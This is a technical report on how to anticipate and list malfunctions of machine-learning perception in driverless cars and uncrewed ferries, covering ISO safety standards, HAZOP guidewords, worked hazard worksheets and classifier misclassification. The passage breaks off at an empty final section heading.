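# Foreseeable malfunctions of machine-learning perception in vehicles and ships

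## What machine-learning perception does and what counts as a malfunction

Machine-learning perception is the part of a driverless vehicle or an uncrewed ship that turns sensor measurements into a description of what objects are nearby, where they are and how they are moving. Engineers build much of it by training neural networks on large sets of labelled examples, chiefly camera images, instead of writing out rules for what a pedestrian or a buoy looks like. Developers of automated driving use such networks widely. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists several reasons why the networks make mistakes. Distant or badly lit objects give an ambiguous image, training data have gaps and wrong labels, and networks do worse on rare cases than on common ones. Some networks also rely on the wrong cue, such as a classifier that separated bears from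 dogs by the snow behind the bears. The report concludes that learned perception will never be perfect and that the design of the whole system has to allow for its errors.

Many of these errors are of known kinds. Engineers can list these kinds before the vehicle first moves, consider how each would affect its behaviour, and prepare for it.

Two invented machines serve as examples. One is a driverless car that travels through a town at 15 m/s (54 km/h) with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. The other is an uncrewed ferry that crosses a harbour at 12 knots (6.2 m/s) with cameras, radar and a receiver for AIS, the automatic identification system by which ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio. The car's sensors all take their own measurements, whereas AIS gives the ferry the position that another vessel reports.

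### From a measurement to a manoeuvre

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 45 m ahead of the car, which is three seconds away at its present speed.

Perception starts with sensors. Cameras record grids of coloured pixels, which are rich in detail but do not measure distance directly. Lidar produces a cloud of points, each with a position in three dimensions. Radar measures range and relative velocity, and works almost as well in darkness as in daylight. Lidar data can be sparse, especially at a distance. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) describes a research car whose lidar scans ten times a second with a resolution of 0.2° horizontally and 0.1° vertically. At 45 m, a person half a metre wide and 1.7 m tall would return at most three columns of about twenty points each. At 100 m, the same person would return about fourteen points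 in all.

The sensors hand time-stamped images, points and radar returns to the detection step, which picks out the regions that seem to contain an object and draws a box round each. Classification then attaches a label from a fixed list, with a score: pedestrian, 93%. Many networks do both jobs in one pass, but they can go wrong separately, since a box can be right and its label wrong. Tracking links the new box to the boxes from earlier frames. The resulting record, a track, gives the object a velocity, here 1.4 m/s towards the road. Sensor fusion merges what the cameras, lidar and radar have each reported into one object with one position. (The order varies, and some designs combine the raw data before any detection takes place.)

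The output is the world model, the list of objects on which the car bases its decisions. The pedestrian is now an entry in that list, with a class, a position 45 m ahead and 4 m to the right of the car's path, and a velocity. The prediction step uses this entry to calculate that in three seconds the pedestrian will have walked 4.2 m, into the path of the car. The decision software compares this forecast with the car's planned trajectory and requests braking, and the brakes engage.

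A mistake early in the chain can cause harm several steps later. Predicting an object's movement often depends on its class, because pedestrians, cyclists and parked cars move differently. Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, cite the crash in which an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. The software repeatedly reclassified her and discarded her motion history each time. At one point it predicted that she would move along the turning lanes, but she was crossing the road.

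The chain has the same steps on the ferry. If a kayak is crossing ahead, the cameras supply an image, the radar perhaps supplies a weak echo, and AIS supplies nothing because this kayak carries no transmitter. Fusion therefore has less data than it would for a cargo ship, and the kayak's entry in the world model may rest on the cameras alone. Class also matters at sea because the duty to give way under the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions, can depend on the other vessel's type. A wrong label can therefore lead the decision software to apply the wrong rule as well as to expect the wrong motion.

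### Why the decision software must treat the world model as true

Molloy and McDermid divide the machine into four elements, Sense, Understand, Decide and Act, and place the critical boundary between Understand and Decide. The decision element has nothing else to check the world model against, so it has to treat the model as ground truth. A correct decision algorithm can therefore produce dangerous behaviour when the model is misleading enough.

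In one example, a Tesla's perception software interpreted the moon as an amber traffic light. Slowing for an amber light is correct, so a review of the decision logic would find nothing to fix. Yet a car that slows on an open road for a nonexistent light may be hit from behind, because drivers behind it have no reason to expect braking.

The world model is never an exact copy of the world, because signals take time to arrive, software takes time to process them, and sensors have finite resolution. At ten camera frames a second, the car travels 1.5 m between frames and the ferry about 0.6 m, before any processing has begun. Molloy and McDermid therefore reserve the term "hazardous internal system state" for a model that differs significantly from reality. What counts as significant depends on the decision being made. They show another Tesla display on which a cloud formation appeared as a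 crossing truck, and judge that error unlikely to be hazardous because it would vanish as the car drove on.

The world model could include estimates of its own uncertainty, and good designs use them. The National Academies give the example of an object 100 m ahead that the vision system cannot identify, where the vehicle should slow down and approach until it can recognize the object. This helps, but the decision software must then rely on an uncertainty estimate from the same perception system. Molloy and McDermid note that the confidence scores of learned models are usually not statistically robust, and that the models are often over-confident on inputs that were rare in training. Caution based on these scores is therefore least dependable for unusual objects, for which the car needs it most.

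### Faults, errors, failures and insufficiencies

Possenti and colleagues restate three terms from ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles. A fault is an abnormal condition that can make a component or system fail. An error is a difference between a computed or measured value and the correct one. A failure occurs when a fault takes effect and ends an intended behaviour.

In the car's lidar, a laser diode that has lost power with age is a fault. The points missing from the far end of the scan are the error, and the failure occurs when the lidar no longer covers the distance its designers intended. A fault need not cause a failure. For example, a dead pixel in the part of a camera image that shows only sky may never affect anything.

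Perception can also go wrong when no part is faulty. A second standard, ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), covers these cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF). It defines a functional insufficiency as an insufficiency of specification or performance. For example, a car's specification is insufficient if its designers never provided for riders of electric scooters, and its performance is insufficient if they provided for pedestrians but the detector loses them against a low sun.

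An insufficiency can exist for years without having any effect. The circumstance in a scene that activates it is called the triggering condition, which is the low sun for the detector just described. ISO describes a chain in which the triggering condition activates the insufficiency in one element, that element produces a deficient output, and the output, alone or together with others, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

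Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, illustrate the chain with a road sign that orders drivers to stop but has a design that is new to the network. The new sign is the triggering condition. The network fails to recognise it because it was not trained on similar signs, and the car may not stop. If the network mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, the car still stops and no hazard results. The output is still wrong, but a test that checked only whether the car stopped would miss the error.

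### Where ISO 26262 ends and ISO 21448 begins

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), the first part of ISO 26262, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour of safety-related electrical and electronic systems. The series is based on the assumption that the intended function is itself safe. ISO 21448 covers functional insufficiencies, including those of algorithms based on artificial intelligence, but excludes faults that ISO 26262 covers.

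An ageing laser diode and fog both shorten a lidar's range, so a pedestrian at the far end of the scan is missing from the world model. The ageing diode falls under ISO 26262 because a component has degraded, whereas fog falls under ISO 21448 because it scatters the laser pulses while the lidar works exactly as its maker built it.

A cracked camera lens that lets in moisture involves both a hardware fault, the crack, and an effect of the weather, condensation. Together they scatter and bend light in ways that change with the temperature and the shape of the crack. If one analyst considered a cracked lens in dry air and another considered condensation on an intact lens, each could judge the effect tolerable and both could miss the combination. Possenti and colleagues call such cases synergistic faults and warn that monitors designed for single faults may not detect them. They compiled their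 list by combining single faults on paper, so it shows what could happen but not how often.

Even outside such mixed cases, the boundary is partly a convention. According to Possenti and colleagues, sensors that drift out of alignment with age may fall under either standard, depending on the analysis. ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, meaning faults built into the design, but defends the separate standard by arguing that the remedies differ. That defence seems fair, since a workshop can replace a diode, but to deal with fog the developer has to add another kind of sensor, improve the software, or narrow the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, traffic and speed for which the system is designed. The wording may change, as ISO has listed the 2022 edition of ISO 21448 as due for revision since October 14, 2025.

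In this report, "malfunction" means any departure of perception, or of its input, from what its designers intended, whether a part broke or a working model reached its limits. ISO 26262 uses a narrower definition, which does not count a lidar degraded by fog as malfunctioning behaviour. The wider definition is useful here because the decision software receives the same defective list of objects in both cases and has to cope with it before anyone has found the cause.

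Neither standard applies to the ferry, because both cover only series-production road vehicles, but the distinction is still easy to apply. A failed radar receiver on the ferry is a fault, while a camera network that cannot pick out a kayak against sun glare on the water has a functional insufficiency.

### What makes a malfunction foreseeable

A malfunction is foreseeable when an engineer can name its kind in advance, even if nobody can say when it will occur or exactly what will trigger it. For example, Abrecht and colleagues cite electric scooters as road users whose arrival nobody foresaw. Many training datasets do not contain them, and a detector would generally label their riders as pedestrians. An engineer who had never imagined scooters could still have foreseen that a detector would give a road user of a type absent from its training data the nearest familiar label, and that the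 system would then predict the wrong speed.

Under this definition, even "perception produces a wrong output" counts as a kind of malfunction, but it is too vague to be useful. A malfunction belongs on the list when its description is specific enough to identify the decision it would adversely affect and to suggest a test that would provoke it. Analysts reach that level of detail by applying guidewords such as "late" or "no" to each function in turn. Even a specific list leaves some triggers unknown. Abrecht and colleagues point out that ISO 21448 also requires developers to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and to keep monitoring vehicles in use.

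ISO applies the word "foreseeable" mainly to misuse by people rather than to malfunctions. ISO 21448 covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops paying attention while an assistance system steers, but not deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. Molloy and McDermid describe a man who sat in the back of a Peugeot while a water bottle on the steering wheel imitated the pull of his hands, which would presumably count as such an act. Passengers and other road users can still misuse a driverless car. For example, a pedestrian might step out because he knows that the car will brake, in which case the perception system may have worked perfectly.

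ISO assigns attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities to another standard, ISO/SAE 21434. This distinction is harder to maintain for perception than for a stolen password, because a printed patch designed to confuse a neural network can make it miss a stop sign without any intrusion into the car's computers. Abrecht and colleagues treat such a patch as an ordinary triggering condition. It makes sense to leave the attacker's motives and means to security analysts and to treat the network's brittleness as a foreseeable insufficiency, since graffiti or mud might expose it as well.

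Foreseeable malfunctions of perception fall into three broad classes. In a misclassification, the object is in the world model with the wrong label, as when the car's software labels a cyclist a pedestrian or the ferry's labels a kayak a buoy. In a missed or delayed detection, the object is absent from the world model or enters it too late for the car to brake or the ferry to turn. The third class is lost, late or corrupted input data, as when a camera stops transmitting, a radar return arrives half a second old, or an AIS message gives a false position. Every later step then uses bad data. Malfunctions in different classes can have similar effects. If a camera freezes and repeats an old frame, a pedestrian who has just left the kerb is missing from the world model, much as if the detector had overlooked him. Sorting malfunctions by origin, as Possenti and colleagues do for sensor faults,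 distinguishes these two cases, which matters because retraining the detector would not fix a frozen camera.

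## How to list the malfunctions before they happen

The three broad classes of malfunction are too coarse to test. "Missed detection" covers both a kayak lost in sun glare and a barge overlooked behind its tug, which call for different safeguards. Safety engineers often break a class down into specific malfunctions with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Chemical engineers follow each pipe in a plant, pair a fixed set of guidewords such as "more" and "less" with properties of the flow such as pressure, and ask what each pair, such as "more pressure", would do at that point.

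Data flow through software in a similar way, and in the 1990s engineers developed SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), a simplified HAZOP for computer systems. They implicitly assumed simple flows, such as single numbers. A camera image contains far more information, so Molloy and McDermid adapted the original HAZOP guidewords to perception.

### From operating conditions to a worksheet

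The perception study needs an existing list of hazards for the whole vehicle or ship. For the ferry, these include holding a course towards another vessel and leaving the channel for shallow water. The study looks for ways a wrong world model could cause them. Molloy and McDermid advise starting it once the designers have chosen the sensors and the type of network. Analysts must also update the worksheet after later changes. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) warns that a gap between the design on paper and the machine as built can greatly undermine a SHARD analysis.

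Listing malfunctions begins with the ODD and a set of scenarios inside it. Molloy and McDermid describe each scenario by its surroundings, goal, restrictions (such as weather), preconditions, actors, trigger and sequence of actions, and by what counts as success or failure. Twomey (2025), in *Socio-Technical Considerations for the Maritime Autonomous Infrastructure*, asks analysts to cover normal operation, reasonably foreseeable abnormal events and emergencies, and to repeat the exercise throughout the ship's life. He points out that an abnormal event that a crew could manage may become an emergency on a ship with nobody aboard.

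The analysts then draw the data flow from each sensor to the decision software. They apply the guidewords at the point where the decision software receives the world model, and use the earlier parts of the diagram to help find causes. Next they choose the parameters, which are the pieces of information the decision needs, such as the distance to the vehicle in front.

Analysts examine each pairing of a parameter with a guideword, and each pairing that makes sense becomes a row in the worksheet. One of Molloy and McDermid's rows concerns a car that uses a camera to stay in its lane. The function is lane centring, the parameter is lane-marking recognition and the guideword is "other than". The deviation is that the software mistakes other markings for lane markings. The hazard is that the car follows a path outside its lane. In the situation "urban road", the consequence is that it enters a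 bus lane, a cycle lane or the pavement and may hit someone. Possible causes include misinterpreted camera data, obscured markings and a conflict with data stored in the car. The last column holds the derived safety requirement, which makes a cause less likely or limits the harm.

The number of cells grows quickly, so the analysts finish by marking duplicates. If they find no malfunction under "less" that they haven't already listed under "no", they note the duplicate and move on.

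The International Electrotechnical Commission, in *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016), treats the examination as a series of sessions, with preparation before and follow-up after. Twomey wants people from maritime operations, shore control, satellite communications and law to attend. Twomey also warns that they may use words such as "handover" in different senses, so a shared glossary is an easy precaution.

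### Ten guidewords for perception

Molloy and McDermid's revised list has ten entries. Some of the examples below are theirs and some are added for illustration.

| Guideword | Meaning for perception | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No | The software fails to identify a relevant element | A pedestrian partly hidden by a tree is missing |
| More | It identifies more elements than are relevant | Joins in the concrete appear as extra taxiway lines |
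| Less | It identifies fewer elements than are relevant | Six children appear as four |
| As well as | It identifies an element that is not there | A cloud appears as a truck |
| Part of | It fails to identify an element that is there | A lorry's cab appears without the trailer |
| Other than | It classifies an element wrongly | A pedestrian appears as a static object |
| Reverse | A value has the wrong sign | A pedestrian walking away appears to approach |
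| Early | It identifies an object sooner than safety requires | The car brakes for a distant object that will be gone in time |
| Late | It identifies an object later than safety requires | A pedestrian appears when the car can no longer stop |
| Intermittent | An element or its class comes and goes between images | A cyclist disappears in every third frame |

The classical list also contains "before" and "after", which concern sequence. Reflected signals can reach a radar in the wrong order, but Molloy and McDermid dropped both words for now because they are interested in what the world model contains, not the order its entries arrived in. The omission seems safe because if swapped frames confuse the tracker, the object will appear to jump or move backwards, and analysts will still find the problem under "other than" or "reverse".

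They added "intermittent" because of real malfunctions, including the repeated reclassification before the Uber crash in Tempe. It is in principle a special case of "no", but an analyst who reads "no" is likely to picture an object that the software never detects, and may not ask what happens to the motion history of an object that is detected only some of the time.

Several of the ten overlap, and "no" and "part of" have almost the same definition. Molloy and McDermid suggest that experience may reduce some of them to false positives and false negatives, although "more" and "less" still help with miscounted groups. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026) used only "loss of function", "more than intended", "less than intended" and "intermittent" for vehicles in a depot, and identified eight hazards. Such a short list may be enough for whole functions,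 but it would be risky for a world model because none of the four terms would lead an analyst to consider a wrong label or a late report.

### What the lane-keeping analysis produced

Molloy and McDermid tried their method on an automated lane-keeping system, which steers the car within its lane and controls its distance from the vehicle ahead. They chose six parameters for camera-based lane centring, including the drivable area and lane curvature, and four for radar-based cruise control, including the distance to the vehicle ahead and its relative velocity. Combining these ten parameters with ten guidewords gives 100 cells. They filled in 46 of these in their tables and considered each one on motorways, other main roads and urban streets.

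Some rows describe deviations that are harmless in themselves. If the radar reports too high a relative velocity, the car leaves a larger gap, which is safe unless another driver cuts into it on a motorway. A "reverse" distance is impossible for a forward-facing radar, because the vehicle ahead would have to be behind the car or inside it. Listing it is still useful because it leads to a requirement to detect and reject such values. Molloy and McDermid recall a medical device that caused two deaths partly because it did not respond to impossible values.

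The 46 rows also omit "early" and "late", although lane curvature that arrives a second late could take the car out of a bend. The supplementary table on emergency braking wrongly lists braking too early as the result of reporting a distance greater than the true one. The car would brake too late, because the obstacle seems farther away than it is. The cruise-control table correctly lists the car getting too close as the result of the same deviation. Someone other than the worksheet's author should check every row, because even a well-structured worksheet can contain a reversed consequence.

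Molloy and McDermid expect critics to say that competent designers would catch such obvious problems anyway. They answer that these problems are turning up in deployed vehicles. That is a good reason to make a list, but it does not prove that their method yields a better one than an experienced engineer would write without it. They offer the analysis to show that the method is feasible.

### A worksheet for the ferry

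One of the ferry's functions is "report vessels ahead", with the parameters existence, class, position and velocity. In this example, the ferry needs 120 m to turn clear of a vessel, so its designers want every vessel in the world model by the time it is 200 m away, which is 32 seconds at 6.2 m/s. Eight of the 40 cells might read as follows.

| Parameter and guideword | Deviation and situation | Hazard and consequence | Possible cause | Derived safety requirement |
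|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence, no | A kayak ahead is missing; low sun | Ferry holds its course and may run the kayak down | Glare hides the hull from the camera; radar echo is weak | Slow to 3 knots when glare covers the view ahead |
| Existence, as well as | A vessel appears where there is none; choppy water | Ferry stops or turns for nothing; a vessel astern may hit it | Radar echoes from waves | Slow down on one sensor's report; turn sharply only if a second agrees |
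| Existence, part of | A tug appears without the barge it is towing; night | Ferry passes close behind the tug and hits the towline or barge | Few tows in the training data | Treat the water behind a tug as occupied until sensors show it is clear |
| Existence, late | A kayak first appears at 80 m | Too little room to turn; collision | Small image; tracker waits for several detections | Report any craft of 3 m or more by 200 m |
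| Existence, intermittent | A kayak comes and goes between waves | Ferry starts to turn, then resumes its course towards the kayak | Waves hide the hull | Keep a lost vessel in the world model for 10 s, with growing uncertainty |
| Class, other than | A kayak has the label "buoy" | Ferry plans for a fixed object and passes too close | Few kayaks in the training data | Allow for movement of any small floating object |
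| Position, late | The AIS position of a motorboat at 10 m/s is 10 s old, so 100 m out | Ferry avoids the old position and steers towards the real one | Delayed or lost AIS messages | Correct each position for its age and compare it with radar |
| Velocity, more | A kayak's crossing speed appears doubled | Ferry holds its course; collision | Speed estimate rests on a few noisy positions | Plan for a range of speeds until the track is steady |

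In the last row, suppose the kayak is 300 m ahead and 60 m to the right of the ferry's path, and crosses at 1.25 m/s. The ferry covers 300 m in 48 seconds, by which time the kayak has moved 60 m and is directly in front of it. If the world model estimates the kayak's speed at 2.5 m/s, the forecast places it 60 m beyond the path. If the estimate is 0.6 m/s, the forecast places it about 30 m short of the path. The ferry does not turn in either case, so "more" and "less" lead to the same hazard and can share a row. In the cruise-control table, "more" leaves a larger gap and "less" a smaller one, so rows that can be merged for one function may need to stay separate for another.

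The same reasoning applied to all 40 cells gives this result:

| Guideword | Existence | Class | Position | Velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Row | Row | As existence, no | Row |
| More | As existence, as well as | No meaning | Row | Row |
| Less | As existence, no | No meaning | Harmless | As velocity, more |
| As well as | Row | As class, other than | As existence, as well as | As existence, as well as |
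| Part of | Row | As class, other than | Row | As velocity, no |
| Other than | As class, other than | Row | Row | As velocity, reverse |
| Reverse | No meaning | No meaning | Impossible | Row |
| Early | Harmless | As class, other than | Harmless | As velocity, more |
| Late | Row | Row | Row | Row |
| Intermittent | Row | Row | As existence, intermittent | As existence, intermittent |

Seventeen rows remain after removing fifteen cells that duplicate others, four that have no meaning (a class has no sign to reverse), three that are harmless and one that is impossible. The system still needs a check that rejects impossible positions, such as a vessel ahead at a range of minus 200 m.

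Whether a malfunction is harmless depends on the situation. If a ferry's perception system underestimates the distance to another vessel, the ferry will turn sooner than necessary, which does no damage in open water but could put it aground in a narrow channel. The analysts should record why they dismissed the cell so that someone can reopen it if the route changes.

Some cells that look redundant describe different malfunctions. In "velocity, no", unlike "existence, no", the vessel is in the world model and only its speed is missing. If the software stores the missing speed as zero, the ferry will treat a moving boat as an anchored one.

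### Starting from parts, commands or conditions

Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system, whereas a HAZOP starts from information. *Model-based Hazard and Impact Analysis* (2015) classes FMEA as a method that works upwards from fault to hazard. On the ferry, an engineer would list the ways in which the radar receiver, the camera heater and the power supply can each fail, and trace the effects. This is the best way to discover that the camera and the radar share a fuse. The vessel-report worksheet could easily miss the shared fuse because it treats each missing vessel separately. FMEA is weak on functional insufficiencies because they involve no worn component to enter in the table.

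In System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, analysts name the losses and hazards, draw who or what controls what, and then ask how each command could be unsafe. A command can be unsafe if it is missing, is given when it does harm, comes too early or too late, or lasts too long or too short a time. The analysts then look for what could cause each unsafe command. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces an expert analysis of automatic emergency braking that lists a missing brake command, a command when there is no risk of collision, a late command, and braking that goes on too long or stops too soon.

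For the ferry, the command might be "turn to starboard". It might never come because a kayak is missing from the world model, a malfunction the HAZOP has already found. It could also fail to come because the on-board software has handed control to a remote operator who believes that the software is still steering. The world model is perfect in this second case, so applying guidewords to it would not reveal the problem. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) similarly claims that STPA may spot dangerous interactions better than more traditional methods, whether they arise from a failure or from a deficiency in the intended function. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, also uses FMEA and fault-tree analysis, which works down from a hazard to its causes.

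There is little experimental evidence for preferring one method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2016), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students apply STPA, FMEA and fault trees to train doors, anti-lock brakes and a traffic collision avoidance system. STPA produced more distinct software safety requirements but took analysts with little or no experience longer. The experiment was not designed to test learned perception.

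STPA is poorly suited to listing perception malfunctions because it includes perception only as a cause of bad commands. An analyst may list "kayak not detected" as a cause of a late turn and never consider the barge behind the tug. Molloy and McDermid accept STPA for the whole vehicle but consider a method based on data flow more suitable for perception.

*Hazard Analysis Process for Autonomous Vessels* (Valdez Banda and Kannos, 2019) shows both the breadth of the approach and this weakness. It covers two autonomous ferries planned for Turku, Finland. One would cross the Aura river, a trip of about 100 m, and the other would carry an estimated 120 passengers about 8 km to the island of Ruissalo. Two experts listed the accidents and hazards, and a wider group then worked through safety controls in four workshops. The analysis produced ten types of accident and fifteen hazards, including overloading,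 a passenger starting a fire and people jumping overboard, none of which would appear in a study of perception.

Two of the fifteen concern perception directly. "Object detection sensor error" has twelve possible causes, from icing to undetectable targets. "AI software failure" also has twelve, including errors in the learning data and a "situation unknown to AI". A kayak labelled as a buoy would fall under the second, but the study is not that detailed, partly because Valdez Banda and Kannos designed their process for the earliest phase, before anyone has planned the ship's systems.

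They also applied the STPA questions in an unusual way, asking how each safety control could fail rather than how an order to the helm or engine could be unsafe. The backup power supply, for example, could be missing, not work, take too long to switch on, or run out too soon. They found 22 such failures for sensor error alone, and named a lack of money as a possible cause of ten of them. People using FMEA or a HAZOP of data flow would not normally consider budgets or skipped maintenance. But because they did not apply the questions to helm or engine orders, the study does not connect a specific perception error with a specific wrong manoeuvre.

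Under ISO 21448, developers first search systematically for functional insufficiencies, then identify the conditions that trigger them, modify the system if the risk requires it, and monitor it in use (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). For the ferry's camera network, they might start with its poor performance on small, low-contrast objects and then look for harbour conditions that would expose this weakness, such as glare, wakes or a dark hull against a dark quay.

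Simulation can extend this search. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) counts a generated scenario as a triggering condition if it exposes a functional gap that makes a safety measure *g* fall below zero at any point. If *g* were the distance between a ferry and a kayak minus 20 m, any scenario in which they came closer than 20 m because of such a gap would qualify. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) combines the ODD's parameters with 21 driving behaviours to produce families of scenarios for such tests. Suspected conditions that remain unresolved after testing should stay on the list. For example, *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) evaluates whether a lidar detector meets or misses its target under a given condition, and treats the result as undetermined when there is too little independent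 data.

Guidewords can help here too, if analysts apply them to the scene instead of the world model. *CV-HAZOP*, by Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, does this for computer vision in general. For example, the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* applies "more" to the number of light sources. One resulting entry is an overexposed image, and another is too few shadows for algorithms that rely on them. Zendel and colleagues report that nine vision experts spent a year on the analysis and produced over 900 entries.

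This search finds hazards that a fault analysis can overlook or underrate. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, consider a car that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception system wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the driver may let go when the car needs steering. In their ISO 26262 analysis, they put this unintended activation in the category with no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible. In their ISO 21448 analysis, they treated it as a hazard that needed further assessment and traced it to a possible flaw in what the network had learned. The example is partly hypothetical, since they assume that the remaining risk is too high instead of measuring it. The search for triggering conditions, however, leaves out hardware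 faults, including the shared fuse.

On the ferry, the HAZOP identifies the towed barge, FMEA identifies the fuse, STPA identifies the confused handover, and the ISO 21448 search identifies the dark hull against the quay. A team with time for only one method should probably choose the HAZOP for perception, as long as someone else is responsible for the whole ship.

A single diagram can also combine the findings. In *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, Zeller extends fault trees with "deficiencies", each of which combines an insufficiency with its triggering condition. He applied the extended trees to a small rover that measures distance by ultrasound and detects pedestrians with a camera. The tree shows which combinations of broken parts and deficiencies would be enough to cause the hazard, a collision, and so where a safeguard is missing. Zeller does not yet have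 a method for assigning probabilities to the deficiencies.

### Whether the list can ever be complete

No one can prove that ten guidewords are enough. Molloy and McDermid themselves added "intermittent" only after real malfunctions had shown the need for it. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022), which analysed an autonomous underwater vehicle, added further guidewords and new causes related to machine learning. The checklist for computer vision, which nine experts could not finish in a year, has since grown to over 1,000 entries according to *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*. A ferry builder's team will therefore not complete its own list in a week of meetings.

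The objection is weaker for the form of a deviation than for its causes. The world model can be wrong about a vessel's existence in exactly two ways, by missing a vessel that is there or by including one that is not. "Other than" covers every wrong label by definition, and any report that comes at the wrong time is early or late. Within a chosen parameter, the guidewords can therefore cover every individual error, but they are vague, so an analyst applying "other than" still has to think of specific confusions, such as between a kayak and a buoy.

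The analysts are more likely to miss a parameter or a scenario. The ferry worksheet has no parameter for a vessel's size or for the uncertainty of its position, and each omission removes ten cells without leaving a visible gap. The worksheet also covers only one deviation at a time. Its seventeen rows form 136 pairs, and a single cause, such as a power dip, could produce several deviations at once. Molloy and McDermid acknowledge that perception systems may be prone to many such common failures and leave them to further study.

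A list of effects can cover causes nobody has thought of. A new kind of craft in the harbour can mislead the decision software only through an entry in the world model. A safeguard will therefore work whatever the cause, but only if the analysts tie it to the deviation in that entry. In the ferry worksheet, the rule to slow down in glare doesn't help if the camera misses a kayak for another reason, but the rule to allow for movement of any small floating object works whatever caused the wrong label.

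The list can also grow with experience. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) suggests using the results of model tests, field tests and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model fail, to find new classes of deviation. Molloy and McDermid point to civil aviation, where engineers keep lists of known hazards for standard functions and extend them for each new design. For example, landing with the wheels out of line became a new entry when Airbus gave the A380 steerable landing gear. Cars may eventually have shared lists too, because their functions are becoming similar. Uncrewed ships are further behind because, as Twomey notes, there are few practical examples and little historical data. The ferry's builders will have to find many of the missing entries in their own trials, then argue in the safety case that the list is good enough.

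## Object misclassification

Analysts record a wrong label under "other than", or under "intermittent" if the label keeps changing. The harm depends mostly on what the decision software does with the label. A car that mistakes a van for a lorry will probably behave correctly, but a ferry that mistakes a kayak for a buoy may hit the kayak.

### How a detector assigns a class

For each region that seems to contain an object, a typical detector computes one raw score for every class on a fixed list. A function called softmax then turns the raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the raw scores for *n* classes are *f*₁ to *f*ₙ, the softmax score of class *k* is

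*p*ₖ = exp(*f*ₖ) / (exp(*f*₁) + exp(*f*₂) + … + exp(*f*ₙ))

The detector assigns each region the class with the highest softmax score, and usually discards the region if that score is below a threshold such as 50%.

Suppose the ferry's detector has only three classes, and a real buoy gets raw scores of 4 for "buoy", 1 for "kayak" and 0 for "motorboat". The softmax scores are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. A floating tree trunk, which resembles nothing in the training data, then gets raw scores of −2, −5 and −6, which indicate a poor fit to all three classes. Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, and these are unchanged, so the softmax scores are the same and the detector again reports a buoy at 93.6%.

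Classifiers are often overconfident about familiar objects too. In *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023) worked on a classifier for the GreenHopper, a vessel meant to cross the Limfjord in Aalborg, Denmark, without a helmsman. They note that softmax scores are often badly calibrated. If the scores were calibrated, nine out of ten objects labelled with a score of 90% would be labelled correctly, but in practice fewer are.

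### Why the label can be wrong

The detector misclassified the tree trunk because its closed list of classes did not include the right one. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in detectors trained on public collections of ship images. These detectors are fast enough for real-time use but recognize only a narrow range of classes, which excludes fires and diver-down flags. A longer list would help only in part. The detector might correctly label the float that carries the flag as a buoy, but the ferry would still have no warning that people are in the water.

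A classifier is more likely to misclassify objects from a class that had few examples in its training set. Becktor and colleagues trained on 1,915 images of leisure craft and 771 of people or kayaks. If a blurred shape fits both classes equally well, a classifier that has learned these proportions will favour leisure craft by 71% to 29%. This is reasonable if the harbour has the same mix as the training set, but the proportion of kayaks may be much higher on a summer weekend.

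Shapes are harder to tell apart at a distance. In an image from a camera with 1,920 pixels across a 60° field of view, a four-metre kayak seen from the side at 200 m is about 33 pixels long. If waves hide the hull and only the paddler's upper body shows, the visible part is about four pixels wide and seven high, and a small buoy would look much the same. When the image contains less detail, the detector's label depends more on how common each class was in training.

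### Stable errors, changing labels and dismissed objects

When a detector misclassifies an object the same way in every frame, its output shows no sign of the error. If it always labels a kayak as a buoy, for example, the track is smooth, the confidence score is high and nothing in the world model looks odd. Only other evidence, such as the object's movement, can reveal the mistake.

A misclassification is easier to notice when the label changes from frame to frame, since a real object does not turn from a vehicle into a bicycle and back. This often means that the object lies near the boundary between two classes, where a slight change in angle or light can flip the label. The consequences depend on the tracker. Some trackers link two detections only if their classes match, so each change of label ends one track and starts another without a velocity estimate.

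A detector can also dismiss a real object as background. Molloy and McDermid describe the resulting hazard on the road, where the software interprets an area as drivable although there is an obstacle in it. This can happen even when the evidence for an object is good. Suppose a detector includes background among its classes and discards any patch of the image in which no single class reaches 50%. If it gives a patch of water 40% for "kayak", 35% for "buoy" and 25% for "background", it discards the patch despite assigning a total of 75% to there being a solid object. The kayak is then missing from the world model because of the detector's threshold, not a camera fault.

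### From the label to the manoeuvre

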